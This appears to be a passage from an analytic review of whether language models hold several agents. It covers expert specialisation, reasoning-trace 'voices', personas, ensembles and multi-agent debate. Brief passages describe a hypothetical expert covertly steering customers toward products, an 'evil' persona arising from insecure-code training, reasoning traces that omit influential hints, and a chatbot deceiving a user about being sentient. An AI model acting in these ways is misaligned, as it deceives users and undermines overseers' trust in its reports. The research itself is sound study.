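Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that both descriptions are incomplete and that experts specialize in narrow tasks. They collected the 20 passages in which an expert changed the hidden state most and had a language model describe the expert's job in one sentence. Using that description, a scoring model was usually good at telling passages where the expert was active from passages where it wasn't. One expert completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", another closes brackets in the typesetting system LaTeX, and a third responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

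Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 experts from a small open model, OLMoE, on new sentences written from the descriptions. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", one expert should respond to "the" and make "room" more likely. The expert being tested was usually among the eight that contributed most to the target word. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this may show little more than that the router chose the expert. But the router didn't choose it in 80% of the sentences written for other experts, so the descriptions do predict when an expert will be active.

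Their statistical argument for narrow tasks is weaker. They sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as a sign of narrow tasks. But merging small clusters into large ones can only shrink this kind of difference, so some of the gap would appear whatever the experts did.

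Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains such as chemistry and the humanities. For three models, they averaged the routing weight each expert received in each domain and listed the top six or eight experts per layer. They measured the overlap between two domains as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. The average overlap was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that share seven experts have an overlap of 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78, so the lists for two domains typically differed by less than one expert.

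Wang, Xu and colleagues call the core of these lists a "standing committee". It has one to five members in each layer and receives up to 70% of the routing weight. When they blocked the committee in a single layer of one model, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%.

That drop is hard to interpret. The damaged model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and it often gave no answer. It had probably lost the ability to take the test, regardless of how much information about chemistry it retained. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare this with blocking other equally active experts. Removing a large part of any layer's output might do similar harm.

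### What an average can hide

These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Suppose that 80% of the tokens in both biology and law are common words and punctuation, which go to experts A and B in equal numbers. The remaining 20% are technical terms, which go to expert C in biology and expert D in law. The top two experts in both subjects are then A and B, so the overlap is 1, the maximum, even though every technical term went to a specialist.

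Something like this seems to happen in the real models. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that committee members regularly handle question marks and words such as "the" and "which", while chemical symbols and financial jargon are scattered among other experts. Like a hospital pharmacist who serves every ward, a committee member could therefore be a narrow specialist, of the kind Herbst and colleagues describe, whose task comes up in every subject.

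Their method may also make the subjects look alike because, by default, it reads the routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions often end with the same few words whatever the subject. Their check on ordinary web text suggests that the committee depends on the kind of text. They repeated the analysis with one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on web pages in ten languages and again found small committees. But in six of the 14 layers they list, the web committee shared no members with the exam committee. Their strict rule for membership may exaggerate the difference, but a core that served all text equally should have changed less.

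Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why routing should behave this way. The router only multiplies and adds, so two similar hidden states must get similar scores. If P is the table of router rows, then for two hidden states h and h′

size of (Ph − Ph′) ≤ (size of P) × (size of (h − h′))

In the example above, a token with the hidden state (2.1, 1) would get scores of 2.2, 1.05, −1.6 and 0.4 and would go to the same two experts. Tokens with very different hidden states can also go to the same experts. The hidden state (3, −5), for instance, gets scores of 2.5, 1.5, −5.5 and −2, so it also goes to experts 1 and 2. On this account, a standing committee reflects whatever the hidden states of different texts have in common, and finding out what experts specialise in is at least as hard as understanding hidden states.

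Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. The model used almost identical experts in its late layers while reading the two texts, but the patterns diverged once it began answering the exam question. The researchers suspect that late layers are already preparing the reply, and this model tends to open its replies in similar ways. If so, the experts used at the end of a prompt partly reflect how the model is about to begin its reply.

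They also had three mixture-of-experts models process solutions to 30 competition problems written by many models. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. This shows that the topic of a text is a poor guide to which experts a model will use to process it. It is weaker evidence against specialisation, because two solvers may use different methods and will certainly use different words.

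Researchers disagree about how easy the experts' roles are to interpret. Herbst and colleagues describe each expert by the passages where it has the most effect, while Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compare everything the experts do. An expert's role could be obvious when it is most active and confusing the rest of the time.

Two studies from November 2026 looked inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined neurons, the individual units within each expert. In six models, they picked the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most on texts from one domain, such as medicine or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. The neurons for one domain were spread unevenly over many experts. Between 13% and 23% of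 the experts held a disproportionate number of the neurons used only for that domain, and the router sent those experts more of the domain's tokens. This uneven spread explains how one team could find domain specialists and another could find experts that serve all domains.

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what each expert adds to a layer's output, not just how often the router chooses it. They trained a second network to describe the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B in terms of about a million features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responds only to the "<=" sign in code for binary search. Because a layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, they could calculate how much of each feature came from each expert. In layer 30, the most heavily weighted expert received 23% of the routing weight on average, but the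 largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of that feature.

About 87% of the features that came mainly from one expert concerned the programming language Java, compared with 2% for the other experts. Another expert covered geometry. But expert 72 supplied features for two unrelated subjects, computer algorithms and physical exercise. That would be an odd combination for a human specialist, so the word "expert" can be misleading.

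An expert's role can also change with further training. Bar Joseph and colleagues found that the last layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B sent Hebrew to a small group of experts but spread English more evenly. After more training on a mix of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English, the model spread the work more evenly, and more experts served both languages.

### Specialists without a router

Dense models have specialised parts too. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) mentions research on "knowledge circuits", small sub-networks that handle particular facts inside trained models. These parts are harder to separate because every token passes through the whole network.

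Herbst and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts and dense designs in 12 models, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and kinds of computer code. For each concept, they looked for the neurons whose activity best predicted whether it was present. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly enough to predict this. In dense models, one neuron usually did much worse, and the predictions improved as they combined up to 64. OLMoE also did better than a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token, so size doesn't explain the difference.

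Disabling parts of a network, as brain damage disables parts of a brain, is a better test of what they do. Riedl and Rosas report disabling attention heads in this way, but the clearest case of a selective loss comes from a mixture-of-experts model. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the expert neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they kept the neurons most important across eleven kinds of text, the model solved only 4% of basic programming problems, although it kept more than 90% of its performance on multiple-choice questions. When they kept those most important for five kinds of writing task, it solved 67% of the programming problems and kept 80% of its multiple-choice performance.

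Both versions lost the same number of neurons, so the loss of programming ability depended on which neurons were removed. This resembles the brain-damaged patients who lose one ability and keep another, and it is good evidence that a network contains partly separate machinery for different tasks. But that machinery only roughly matches the experts that engineers defined, because a single expert can contain neurons for different tasks. A dense model can also have specialized parts, even though it has no experts.

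### Does an expert do anything of its own?

The eight experts that process a token all receive the same hidden state. Any earlier word may have contributed to that state, so the experts are also unlike Fodor's encapsulated modules. Experts in the same layer don't receive one another's outputs, and an expert influences other experts only by changing the hidden state that later layers receive.

An expert's only record of earlier tokens is what attention has put into the hidden state. Given the same hidden state, it always produces the same output. That output is a list of numbers, and the model produces a word only after all its layers have run.

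The bracket-closing expert can't notice when it fails or try something else, though it might still seem to have a goal. If other experts outweigh it and the model leaves a bracket open, it does nothing until the router next selects it. We couldn't tell whether Minsky's Work would switch to other means, but here we can inspect the mechanism and see that the expert wouldn't.

Training also doesn't usually give the experts competing interests. The four networks in Dulberg's simulated creature had separate rewards, but training a standard mixture-of-experts model adjusts all the experts together to improve the same prediction of the next token. An expert is therefore not an agent by List's conditions. The eight experts that process a token are not a group agent either, because none of them is an agent.

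### Experts from different owners

This answer depends partly on how engineers train the experts. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose experts can come from different organisations, none of which has to share its data. A hospital could contribute an expert trained on its records without showing the records to anyone.

The process starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on web text. Each data owner copies the feed-forward networks from all 32 layers and places the copies beside the originals, forming a mixture with two experts. The owner then trains only the copies, and the router's row for them, on private data, while the attention layers and original networks stay frozen. Someone then collects the owners' experts and stacks their router rows into one table. This requires no training on the combined private data, so two private experts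 may never have been used together before they are combined.

The researchers tested this with seven data sets that stood in for private ones, including news, mathematics and computer code. The combined model had eight experts and used four per token. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, against 42.4 for the public model. A rival method, which trains complete models separately and averages their predictions, scored 47.6, although it was better at programming. Mixing the experts inside the network lets the model use different combinations of them at different layers, even for a single token.

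These experts look more like members of a group than Qwen3's do. They were trained on different data for different owners, and removing one has little effect on the rest. Without the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. In an ordinary mixture, by contrast, blocking a few heavily used experts in one layer was enough to wreck the model.

FlexOlmo's experts are not fully independent, because each one trains alongside the same frozen public network. This common reference lets experts trained separately produce outputs that fit together. In a smaller test with four experts, the researchers trained each expert without the frozen network, and the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, while the score in mathematics fell from 51.5 to 19.3. People on a committee can combine knowledge they learned separately because they share a language. FlexOlmo's experts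 can combine theirs only because they began as copies of one network and kept the same attention layers.

A FlexOlmo expert also can't write a sentence by itself. It has no attention layers, so it can't relate one word to another. Adding the frozen attention layers makes it a complete language model, but every other expert in the mixture needs those same layers. The drives in Hearn's creature depended on shared parts in the same way. A judge can decide to resign from a court, whereas the data owner decides whether to withdraw an expert from FlexOlmo.

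An expert with its own aim is easier to imagine here than in an ordinary mixture. An owner could train one expert to steer conversations towards the owner's products, while the others had learned only to predict text. Their outputs would pull the hidden state in different directions, which resembles a conflict between subagents. To pursue its aim over a whole conversation, though, the expert would have to respond to what the customer had said and whether the product had come up. It would receive that information through the shared hidden state and influence the next word through the same state, so its aim would be hard to separate from the model's.

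## Many voices and characters in one language model

The experts inside a network don't write separately, but the whole network's text can read like a discussion among several people. This is most noticeable in reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length, in a reasoning trace, before they answer. When one such model, DeepSeek-R1, had to reword the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", its trace contained a suggestion, then the objection "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original", and also "Wait, that's not a word."

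Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that the models' reasoning traces simulate a group whose members differ in personality and expertise, and that this simulation helps the models reason. The phrase "societies of thought" recalls Minsky's theory, but Minsky's parts were different pieces of machinery, whereas one network writes all the voices in a trace, token by token.

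### Counting the voices

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, ordinary chat models that come from the same base models. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often each reasoning trace contained a question followed by its answer, a shift in perspective, a conflict between perspectives or a reconciliation of them.

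Longer traces have more chances to include each of these behaviours, so the researchers compared models on the same problem and adjusted for length. The table shows how many percentage points more often the reasoning model's traces contained each behaviour.

| Comparison | Question and answer | Shift of perspective | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 35 | 21 | 19 |
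| QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B | 46 | 38 | 34 |

This is good evidence that training in reasoning changes how models write, beyond making their output longer. It is much weaker evidence of several debaters, because the judge's definitions are broad. Any move to a different idea, assumption or approach counts as a shift of perspective. A student working alone who writes "Try 3? That gives 12. No, too big" has asked a question, answered it and disagreed.

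The judge also divided each trace among voices and filled in a short personality questionnaire for each one. It found seven voices in the rewording task, including an inventive one and one that tried to preserve the original meaning. To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (rank correlation 0.86), and when there were two speakers, it assigned 82% of the words correctly.

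But all of those debates had between two and eight speakers. The check shows that the judge can tell real speakers apart, but not whether it would also find several people in the notes of one person thinking hard. Someone could test this by giving the judge diaries, laboratory notebooks or exam scripts.

*DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) interprets the same kind of text in the opposite way. It calls QwQ-32B a "monologue" reasoner whose thinking lacks diversity, and treats a string of sentences beginning "Wait" as one reasoner losing concentration. When the researchers joined ten competition problems into one prompt, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 74% to 27%, and in some traces it worked on the first question and ignored the others. Models they trained to write explicit dialogues did better on such combined questions.

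### Does the debate do the work?

Kim and colleagues also tested whether changing the conversation changed the answers. They took a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and broke its hidden states down into 32,768 features, much as Zhuo and colleagues did with the output of experts. One feature is active on words such as "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation. They added this feature to the hidden state at every token while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

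Adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% on 1,024 puzzles, and all four conversational behaviours became more common. The model also checked its results against the target about six more times per trace. The feature clearly affects performance, but "Oh!" may help by prompting another attempt, regardless of who is supposed to be speaking. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and three similar strategies account for only about a fifth of the gain. The rest could come from a clash of perspectives or from anything else the feature changes.

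Subtracting the feature made the traces flat and declarative and reduced all four conversational behaviours, yet accuracy fell only from 27.1% to 23.8%. If internal debate were the main source of the model's ability, suppressing it should have lowered accuracy more.

Experiments that block particular words suggest the same thing. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), penalizing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" barely lowered accuracy on 500 mathematics problems and shortened answers by about 1,000 tokens each. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) takes its list of blocked words from QwQ-32B, and the shorter traces also kept acceptable accuracy. But a model could still doubt and check itself without these words. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proposes a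 way to test whether reflection continues in other forms.

Kim and colleagues trained a base model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown by reinforcement learning. Correct answers determined 90% of the reward and format the other 10%, so nothing rewarded conversation directly. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common throughout, while shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined as the model needed fewer of them. By step 120, the judge found two personas, one methodical and one exploratory, and "we" had begun to appear in the trace.

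Conversational habits therefore seem to be useful, or at least to accompany something useful. But the model had already learned from human writing, in which people argue, ask questions and say "we" even when working alone. Reinforcement learning may have favored the style that goes with trying things and checking them.

In a further test, the researchers first showed some models solutions written as dialogues and others solutions in a single voice. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the first group reached about 38% accuracy and the second 28%. With a different base model, the accuracies at step 150 were 40% and 18%. This is fairly strong evidence for the dialogue format, but the sample monologue goes straight to the solution, so the dialogues may also have taught more trial and error. Monologues with false starts would be a fairer comparison.

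A trace also may not show how the model reached its answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that it is dangerous to treat traces as a record of human-like thinking. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for acknowledging hints that had influenced its answers, so in many cases its trace left out a hint that mattered.

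### From one model to all intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom worked on the Countdown experiments, draw a much larger conclusion in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*. They argue that intelligence is always plural and social. In their view, a reasoning model that looks like a single thinker contains a "community conversation" that causally accounts for its advantage on hard tasks. They also argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than better individual brains. For example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They therefore expect more powerful AI to come from richer societies of people and AI agents, not from one giant mind.

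The causal claim goes further than the experiments support. The steering experiments tested a small model on one arithmetic game, and the training experiments used models with 3 billion parameters. For the large reasoning models, the link between conversation and accuracy is only a correlation. Kim and colleagues are more careful about what a trace is, and leave open whether it is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

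The history doesn't settle that question either. Even if people learn to reason by arguing with others, as Evans and colleagues believe, someone who has learned this can argue both sides alone and still be one person. The scribe's case is different, because the accounts depended on many people who each knew things the others didn't. The voices in a trace have no private information, since each new token can draw on everything already in the KV cache. They also seem to share the goal of getting the answer right.

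### What are we talking to?

Unlike a voice in a trace, which may last for a sentence, a character can last for a whole conversation. *Going Nova* describes a man called Bob whose chatbot had persuaded him that it was a sentient being named Nova. Someone trying to change his mind told the chatbot to drop the role and become "Robert", who spoke stupidly and explained how the chatbot had deceived Bob. Bob then asked for Nova back, and Nova admitted that it was not self-aware. The conversation contained at least two characters, and the same weights could have been in use in any number of conversations with other people.

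The philosopher David Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who have met such characters, and he calls the typical one "Aura". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* he asks what these users are talking to. He speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires so that he does not first have to settle whether language models have minds. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had that belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers conceding that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them. A system with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires therefore meets Dennett's standard for agency more easily than List's, which requires real beliefs and desires.

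Chalmers wants a candidate that really processes the conversation, lasts through it, has coherent quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires that match how it appears, and forms one unified system. He considers four main candidates.

| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The abstract function that the weights define | It never changes during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones |
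| Hardware instance | A machine running the model | One conversation may move between machines, and one machine may serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model running on one conversation, on whatever machines | A service may switch models halfway through |
| Thread | A series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation so far | It may be spread over several machines and models |

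He prefers the thread. Each instance receives the history that the last one left, so the link between them is roughly memory. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which one human being has separate work and home selves, and he sympathises with the view that psychological links matter more than the shared body.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks the lasting character is an illusion. Successive replies may come from data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, so nobody is present throughout. Birch compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor each time. A detailed transcript of the last appointment doesn't turn the new doctor into the old one. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* answers with Chalmers's example of the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many machines implement the cart, yet customers can put things in it and find them there later.

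Keeling and Street (2026) point out in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that two copies of one model are far more alike than two doctors are. If the second doctor had the first one's memories and dispositions, we might well accept that they were psychologically continuous. Birch also relies on mixture-of-experts models, which he says send a query to the most relevant sub-network. That part of his argument fails because these models route each token separately, inside one network.

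### A plan that lasts from word to word

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, think that Birch overlooks how much passes from one token to the next inside the model. They calculate that after 100 tokens, Llama 3 70B can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 stored signals to make its next prediction, one for each combination of attention head, layer and earlier token. Some of these signals resemble intentions. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the line began, and it guided the words up to "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

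If the service moves the conversation to another machine running the same model, that machine usually rereads the transcript and rebuilds nearly the same cache, including the plan to end on "rabbit". A different model would build its own cache and might continue with "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit." Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a different model means a different mind, so they prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread.

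The example shows that a transcript alone doesn't preserve a plan. But Birch is still partly right, because a transcript and the right weights together are enough to recover it. The model needs no private state that persists between replies. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) similarly argues that a chatbot's apparent memory of past conversations may come from old logs and profile fields that outside software supplies each time.

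Keeling and Street place a chatbot's character in the exchange between the user and the model, so it can survive a change of model. They compare it with characters in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. When Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard, we can predict much of the game from what the Queen and the Bard seem to want. There are still only two minds at the table, because Roberta's and Callum's own aims explain the game more simply. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different because we have no equally useful way to describe what happens in terms of a player behind it. Their argument depends on their view that if attributing mental states to something usefully predicts its behavior, it has those states, which List would reject.

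### Directions for personality

Researchers have found that some characters correspond to measurable patterns inside a model. To find a persona vector, they compare hidden states when the model shows a trait with hidden states when it doesn't:

v = (average h with the trait) − (average h without it)

They can then strengthen the trait by adding some of this vector, or weaken it by making α negative:

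new h = h + αv

For example, if the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), their difference v is (2, −1). With α at 0.5, adding αv changes a hidden state of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a way to control and monitor a model's character without retraining it.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps many characters by having three models play 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and bohemian, and averaging the hidden states for each role. In one model, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles; in another, it took 19. The most important direction ran from helpful roles such as teacher and librarian to ghosts and demons. Models sometimes drifted away from the helpful end during ordinary conversations, and as one drifted, it began to talk like Aura. Holding the model near the helpful end stopped this.

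Beckmann and Butlin tested how a character carries over from one reply to the next. They took a conversation in which a model had become Aura-like and altered only the cache, the model's stored record of its own earlier replies. They shifted it along this direction and left the transcript unchanged. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original cache and a language model with the edited one. This covers one model and one conversation, but it is direct evidence that a character is partly stored in the cache.

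Some of these characters seem to want different things. Training a model on insecure code can make it recommend violence in unrelated conversations, apparently by moving it towards a general "evil" persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Oscar Gilg and colleagues in which one direction in a model's activations tracks how much the model prefers a task. In the ordinary assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for phishing emails, but in the evil persona it is strongly active for phishing emails.

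An acted role changes a model less deeply. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed further into the character doesn't. The voices in a reasoning trace look more like acted roles. One could test this by checking whether the preference direction changes when the trace switches from one voice to another.

### One agent, several, or one imitating several

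The voices in a trace are most likely one agent's way of working, since there is no evidence that any of them has its own information or goals. Personas are better candidates for separate agents because their preferences can differ. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that a new mind begins when a conversation moves from the assistant to a persona called Aura. They also consider a comparison that supports the opposite view, with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed when an iron rod went through his brain. Most people think Gage survived as the same person, and the new persona keeps access to everything the old one stored. In List's terms, it is simpler to call this one agent whose goals have changed.

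They also discuss a stranger possibility, that one persona is a single mind wherever it appears. A user who loses an account and gets a persona called Aura to reappear in a new conversation may feel that the same Aura has returned. But suppose one user tells Aura that a meeting is on Tuesday and another tells it Thursday. In each conversation, Aura will act on the day it was given, and nothing in the model will detect the contradiction.

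A language model's own account of whether it is one agent or many is weak evidence, because the answer can depend on how the model was trained. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five different answers to what "I" refers to, including the weights, the instance and the whole family of models.

By List's conditions, the best candidate for an agent is the model at work on one conversation, if it really has representations and goals. A thousand simultaneous conversations would then be a thousand agents with much the same character. They would form an aggregate, like the people who run to the gazebo when it rains. They behave alike because they share weights, not because any of them knows what the others are doing.

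## Ensembles and agents that exchange text

A thousand separate conversations with one model form an aggregate. A short program can turn the copies into an ensemble by asking each one the same question and reporting the most common answer, even though no copy reads what another wrote. Researchers can find out what messages add by comparing ensembles with teams of agents that read one another's messages.

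### Counting votes

Suppose three models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, because any of the three could be the one that is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single model.

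The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, his jury theorem, in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions as voters who choose between two options, are equally reliable, are right more often than wrong, and vote independently. As the number of such voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that the majority of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time has a 93.8% chance of being right, but this falls to 84.5% if we know that they split 8 to 6. Once we know the votes, only the margin matters, so two advisers who agree are as likely to be right as the majority in that split.

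The assumption of independence fails. Suppose 40% of the questions contain a trap. Each model is right on 90% of the ordinary questions but only 40% of the trap questions, so it still scores 70% overall. The majority of three is right on 97.2% of the ordinary questions and 35.2% of the trap questions, or 72.4% overall, so most of the gain expected from independent voters is lost. Adding more voters lowers the score. A very large group would get every ordinary question right and every trap question wrong, scoring 60%, which is lower than any member's score. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the error rate of a growing group approaches the share of questions on which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

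A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes n voters are worth when their mistakes have an average correlation of r:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation r for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. The panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

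Some of those shared mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items according to how much the 100 people disagreed, and most of the shortfall remained. Models also share mistakes on exam questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting doesn't identify which one. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so a panel of more accurate models may not be more accurate as a group.

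Asking one model many times has a similar limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Repeated answers from one model vary randomly around an average, and combining them removes this variation. But the average is wrong, and other models tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

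Combining members that share a model can still improve accuracy if they receive different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that used the same model, each with different examples, to identify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. About a quarter of each classifier's mistakes were ones the other two didn't make. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier.

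An ensemble of this kind is still an aggregate, with a procedure for counting its members' votes. The vote doesn't change what any member represents or does next, and the system pursues no goal that its members lack. If the questions are logically connected, the ensemble's answers may even contradict one another, as in the discursive dilemma.

### More samples, more thinking or more agents

A team of five agents that exchange messages for three rounds runs its model about 15 times. If it beats one agent that runs the model once, the reason may be the extra computing and not the conversation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the possible causes by which calls read which outputs. A thread is a series of model calls in which each call reads only the question and the thread's own earlier output. A developer can add samples by running several threads and combining their answers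 with a fixed rule such as a vote, or add thinking by letting one thread run longer. The system has more agents only if at least one call reads what another thread wrote. A system that takes a vote among ten threads' answers is therefore an ensemble, but it becomes a multi-agent system if a model reads the ten answers and writes the final one.

A 2025 study by Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Yixuan Li compared debate among agents with voting. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, one model answering once scored 67.0%, and five agents that debated scored 71.5%. A simple vote on the five agents' initial answers scored 74.7%, so the gain over a single model came from combining several answers, and the debate reduced it by 3.2 points.

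Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine such studies, containing 516 multi-agent set-ups.

| What the multi-agent systems were compared with | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model answering once | −3.2 points |
| Several answers from one model, combined without discussion | −5.1 points |
| One agent under the same limit on some resource, such as thinking tokens | −1.2 points |

The rows cover different sets of studies, so the differences between them mean little. A better test uses only the comparisons that set a multi-agent system against both a single answer and several combined answers from a single model. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of these, but in 53 of the 123 it did not beat the combined answers. Most of those 53 leads over the single answer were small enough to be due to chance.

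The average can't show how often teams help in general, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the nine studies without a systematic search and six of them were sceptical audits. One study supplied 180 of the 516 set-ups. When the single model could answer several times or use a similar amount of computing, teams did better on average in only one study, which had two set-ups and didn't match computing question by question. The audit is better evidence that many reported gains came from an unfair comparison.

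Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 250 questions from a hard multiple-choice exam. After three rounds the debaters scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The difference is within the margin of error, so the debate could be better, but by a few points at most. When each agent instead received messages about a different question, the score was still 55.0%, so the content of the messages hardly mattered for this small model.

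Debate also made the group more uniform. The debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. A simple model of conformity helps to explain when this does harm. Let a be the chance that a round of talk makes a wrong agent right, b the chance that it makes a right agent wrong, and p the share of agents who are right. One round changes p by

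(1 − p) × a − p × b

which is negative whenever p is above a ÷ (a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, while a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Real agents are probably harder to sway when several others agree with them, and the formula ignores this. It still gives a reason to expect that the same amount of discussion could help weak models and hurt strong ones.

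### One model playing every part

Many multi-agent systems are workflows, in which agents have fixed roles. One might plan a program, another write it, and a third test it and accept it or send it back. Often every agent is the same model with different instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that in such cases one model can do the whole job in a single conversation, and gives conditions under which the single model and the workflow produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities.

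A language model's next message depends only on its parameters and the text it receives. The planner's first message therefore has the same probabilities whether a separate copy or the single model writes it. Given the same first message, the coder's instructions and the history are the same in both arrangements, so the second message also has the same probabilities. The same argument applies to every later message.

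The argument requires that tools, such as a program that runs code, always return the same result for the same input. Whatever chooses the next agent must rely only on the visible history and the tools' results. The computer must also pick words by a fixed rule or use the same random numbers in both cases. The formal set-up also assumes that every agent reads the same history, and this assumption matters most for counting agents.

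In practice the match is only approximate, because the single conversation keeps everything, including text that separate agents wouldn't have received. The study used workflows built by AFlow, an automatic design program, and ran them with GPT-4o mini on six tests of programming, mathematics and reading. Moving a workflow into one conversation changed its score by between −3.7 and +1.0 points, lowering it on four of the six tests. Workflows from the study's own design program did equally well or slightly better in one conversation. The estimated cost usually fell, because the model could reuse its KV cache instead of reading the history again for every agent. On one reading test, it fell from $1.44 to $0.53.

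The researchers note that one model can't simulate a team of different models in this way. But mixing models doesn't guarantee a gain. On another reading test, a workflow that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5, better than any workflow using only GPT-4o mini but worse than the best one using only Haiku.

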